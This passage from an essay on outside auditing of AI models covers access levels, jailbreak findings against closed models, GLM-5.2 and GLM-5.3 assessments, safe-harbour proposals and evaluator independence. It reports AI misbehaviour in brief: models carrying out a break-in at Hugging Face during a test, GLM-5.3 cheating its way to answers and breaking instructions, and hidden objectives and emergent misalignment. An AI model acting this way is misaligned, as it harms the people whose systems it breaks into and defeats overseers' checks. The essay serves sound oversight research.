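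Developers can combine these levels or skip some. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in a closed model by using the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to ordinary customers.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than a model's answers to prompts. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. She can also fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities, or look for the cause of a behaviour in its activations. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation, the developer's own test results and other material outside the model. They thought developers could allow this without giving the weights away, by using research interfaces, secure rooms and contracts.

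In the hidden-objective audit, the only team that failed was the one limited to prompting the model, which fits this argument. The successful teams also had the training data, which a download seldom includes, so an auditor in the developer's office may learn more than someone who downloads the model.

On-site auditors can also study models that the developer uses internally and may never publish. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, as saying that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to start during training. The break-in at Hugging Face supports their case, because OpenAI's models carried it out during a test, and publishing the weights afterwards would have been too late to prevent it.

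For researchers with little money, a public service can be more useful than a download. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000, even with the weights stored in a compressed form. They list a hosted price of $5 per million tokens of input and $16 per million of output. At that price, 10,000 tests with 1,000 tokens each way would cost

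10 × $5 + 10 × $16 = $210.

Renting processors narrows the gap, but a student could pay for the hosted tests out of her own pocket.

Solaiman and colleagues note that a local copy of a model's weights stays the same, and that a service's content filters can distort users' idea of the model's performance. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a copy that the company hosted itself. Anyone who doubts the results can repeat the tests on the same weights years later, whereas the operator of a closed service may have replaced the model by then.

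### SaferAI's assessment of GLM-5.2

The non-profit SaferAI did not need Z.ai's help to assess GLM-5.2, because anyone could download the model or use it through Z.ai's service. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology. CAISI had seen it refuse most openly malicious requests, so the wording of the tasks probably mattered.

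Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer journalists' questions about it, so SaferAI gave the public information that Z.ai had not. SaferAI's head, Henry Papadatos, thinks companies "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", so a developer that publishes its models might not have invited him to test one.

SaferAI had a different problem with Claude Opus 4.7, which refused so consistently that the testers could not finish the cyber benchmark. The refusals are reassuring about the safeguards, but they don't show what the model could do for someone who got past them. The better a closed model's safeguards are, the less an ordinary user can learn about its capabilities. AISI and CAISI avoided this problem when they compared Kimi K3 with American models, because they could test the American models with the outer safeguards switched off. An outsider needs the developer's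 agreement to do the same.

Prompting alone can still reveal many weak safeguards. The Next Web also reports that another non-profit, FAR.AI, got past the safeguards of two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. It found hundreds of jailbreaks that each work for many harmful requests. When outsiders find weak safeguards in a closed service, the developer can repair them for all users, including those who misuse the model.

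### Protecting testers whom nobody invited

Testing a closed model for harmful answers often means breaking the service's rules. The company may close the tester's account, and in some countries the tester might fear a lawsuit. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that these risks discourage useful research. They asked developers to offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow their disclosure rules. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend those people's accounts for testing.

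The technical promise is harder to keep because a researcher testing whether a model can be made to give dangerous instructions may send the same prompts as a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent organisations, such as universities, could help decide who qualifies. This would give the developer less control over the choice, but capable amateurs without a university post may still be left out.

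A tester who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a centre to pass reports on to every affected company. The centre would be useful because a jailbreak for one company's model often works on others, so if a tester tells only one company, the rest may stay exposed without knowing it.

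Developers have adopted some of these ideas, mostly under conditions they set themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous biology questions, but it chose the participants and made them sign a confidentiality agreement. Such rewards attract skilled people to flaws the developer already worries about, so they would not have paid anyone to discover emergent misalignment, which nobody expected.

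### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would keep the weights private for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safety controls. Axios reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that Z.ai released the weights on 28 August and that the company described the extra assessment as comprehensive.

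According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, people could already use the model through Z.ai's service, with subscriptions from $18 a month. During the delay, Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. Until Z.ai released the larger model's weights, however, the public could not fine-tune that model or run it unobserved. If a partner had found something alarming, Z.ai could have cancelled the release and shut down the service.

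Two weeks is enough for a good team to run standard benchmarks, try known jailbreaks and do some fine-tuning, but it is short for a full assessment. CAISI needed 22 days for GLM-5.2 and did not search for backdoors. Evaluators also need money. One told Axios that a responsible test of whether models can exploit unpublished vulnerabilities would require buying some, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

The first public assessments by outsiders came after the weights were released. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September, 20 days after the release. They published their own results 12 days later. A month after that, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular had caught the model breaking instructions. These dates don't show how long each test took, and some of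 the testers may have started late. But by the time these findings were published, Z.ai could no longer withdraw the model.

Fasano and colleagues later reported that simple tricks usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Two weeks should have been long enough to discover this. Either the partners missed it, or Z.ai knew and could not or did not fix it before the deadline. More time would have helped only if the partners had missed the problem, or if Z.ai had been willing to hold the release until it was fixed.

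The delay helped the owners of vulnerable software even less. Maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a reported flaw, and most of the flaws on Z.ai's own list were still under embargo ten days before it published the weights. Two weeks can be enough time to find obvious problems with a model, but it is far too short for defenders to patch the software flaws the model can find.

Z.ai also chose its testers. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and several security companies, including Qi An Xin and Venustech, among those that worked with Z.ai on testing. The article appeared two days after the launch, so these may not have been the partners during the delay. They are probably well qualified to judge hacking skills, but all of them are Chinese, so people in other countries who distrust Z.ai have little reason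 to accept their word. SaferAI had less access to GLM-5.2 than a partner might have had, but Z.ai had no say in what SaferAI tested or published.

### When developers choose their inspectors

Even skilled auditors may not be independent if they need the developer's permission. The developer can exclude critics, restrict what other auditors publish, or stop inviting them. A government that controls access can do the same. This is the main objection to replacing public release with structured access, and the record so far supports much of it.

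The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, says that its members use outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to give useful results. This is a sensible way to organise testing, but it lets the developer decide when and how deeply outsiders look. In 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic's outside evaluators could publish independently only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their findings.

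In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for evaluators to work inside their companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and that OpenAI defended cuts that protected confidential information.

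OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Mowshowitz also points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. For the same reason, nobody could make it keep Altman's promise.

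Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. A report could contain a working jailbreak or explain how to build a model that the developer considers dangerous. Reports of software flaws can be dangerous too, but coordinated disclosure sets a deadline after which the researcher can publish. An evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish has no such deadline.

An evaluator may also withhold criticism without any explicit restriction. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company he is assessing and an invitation to assess its next model, and who makes his report favourable without being asked. Bak-Coleman argues that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, overlook recent employment and pending job offers, and cannot stop the prospect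 of future access from influencing a current evaluation.

Public weights have a clear advantage here. A researcher who has downloaded GLM-5.2 can publish a harsh report without losing access to the model. The developer could refuse to give her early access to its next model, but it could not stop her from testing that model after release. Some conflicts of interest can remain, since she may want a job with the developer or depend on a donor who owns shares in it.

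### Ways to protect independence

#### A legal right of access

A law could require developers to give qualified researchers access to their models, including researchers they would rather exclude. Seger and colleagues thought governments would have to enforce safe practices for sharing models, because developers might not adopt them voluntarily. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent. It requires the largest online platforms to give certain data to researchers vetted by a national regulator. A platform can object that this would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides.

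That law was written for platform data, and mistakes in granting access to model weights would be more dangerous. A thief who copied the weights from an auditor's computer could publish them, so a law covering weights would probably have to require auditors to work on-site or through a secure research interface. It would also transfer the choice of inspectors to a government, which may have its own favourites. American officials might hesitate to let a Chinese laboratory inspect Claude, however skilled its staff.

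#### Several accrediting bodies

Letting any one of several organisations approve inspectors would make it harder to exclude a critic. Suppose each of three bodies has a 30 per cent chance of approving a particular critic. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If they share the same outlook and so always reach the same decision, it stays at 30 per cent.

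The bodies may find it difficult to be independent of one another in such a small field. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds that many of the Forum's members share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. Guidelight's chief executive, for example, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Twelve organisations with similar backgrounds and donors provide less of a check than twelve unconnected ones would. Still, such ties don't prove that anyone's findings are wrong, and people who have worked at an AI company may know best where to look for problems.

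More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks each company to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let them say publicly where they disagree. That could reveal when one evaluator has been too lenient. It would not help a critic whom no company admits, so testing like SaferAI's, which requires nobody's approval, would still be necessary.

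#### A right to publish

In its letter, the Forum also asks for full editorial control for evaluators, no payment that depends on their findings, and disclosure of the terms of their access. The last condition is the easiest for outsiders to check. If an evaluator says it had three days and no access to the weights, and that the company edited its report, readers can discount its conclusions accordingly.

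METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried an intermediate arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see non-public evidence for a report on whether AI agents might cause harm inside those companies. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report. METR says on its website that the companies have also given it free use of their models.

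Under these terms, a company can withhold a fact but can't rewrite the conclusion. Readers must still trust METR when a conclusion rests on withheld evidence. An independent referee could check whether the company had a good reason to withhold it, much as the regulator does under the European law. A fixed deadline for publication could work for flaws the developer can repair, but not for details that would still be dangerous once published.

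An evaluator's right to publish will be seriously tested when the evaluator finds something that could stop a valuable release and wants to publish the evidence, but the company calls it a trade secret. The agreements companies have signed so far are voluntary, so even if the evaluator won the dispute, the company could refuse to let it inspect the next model.
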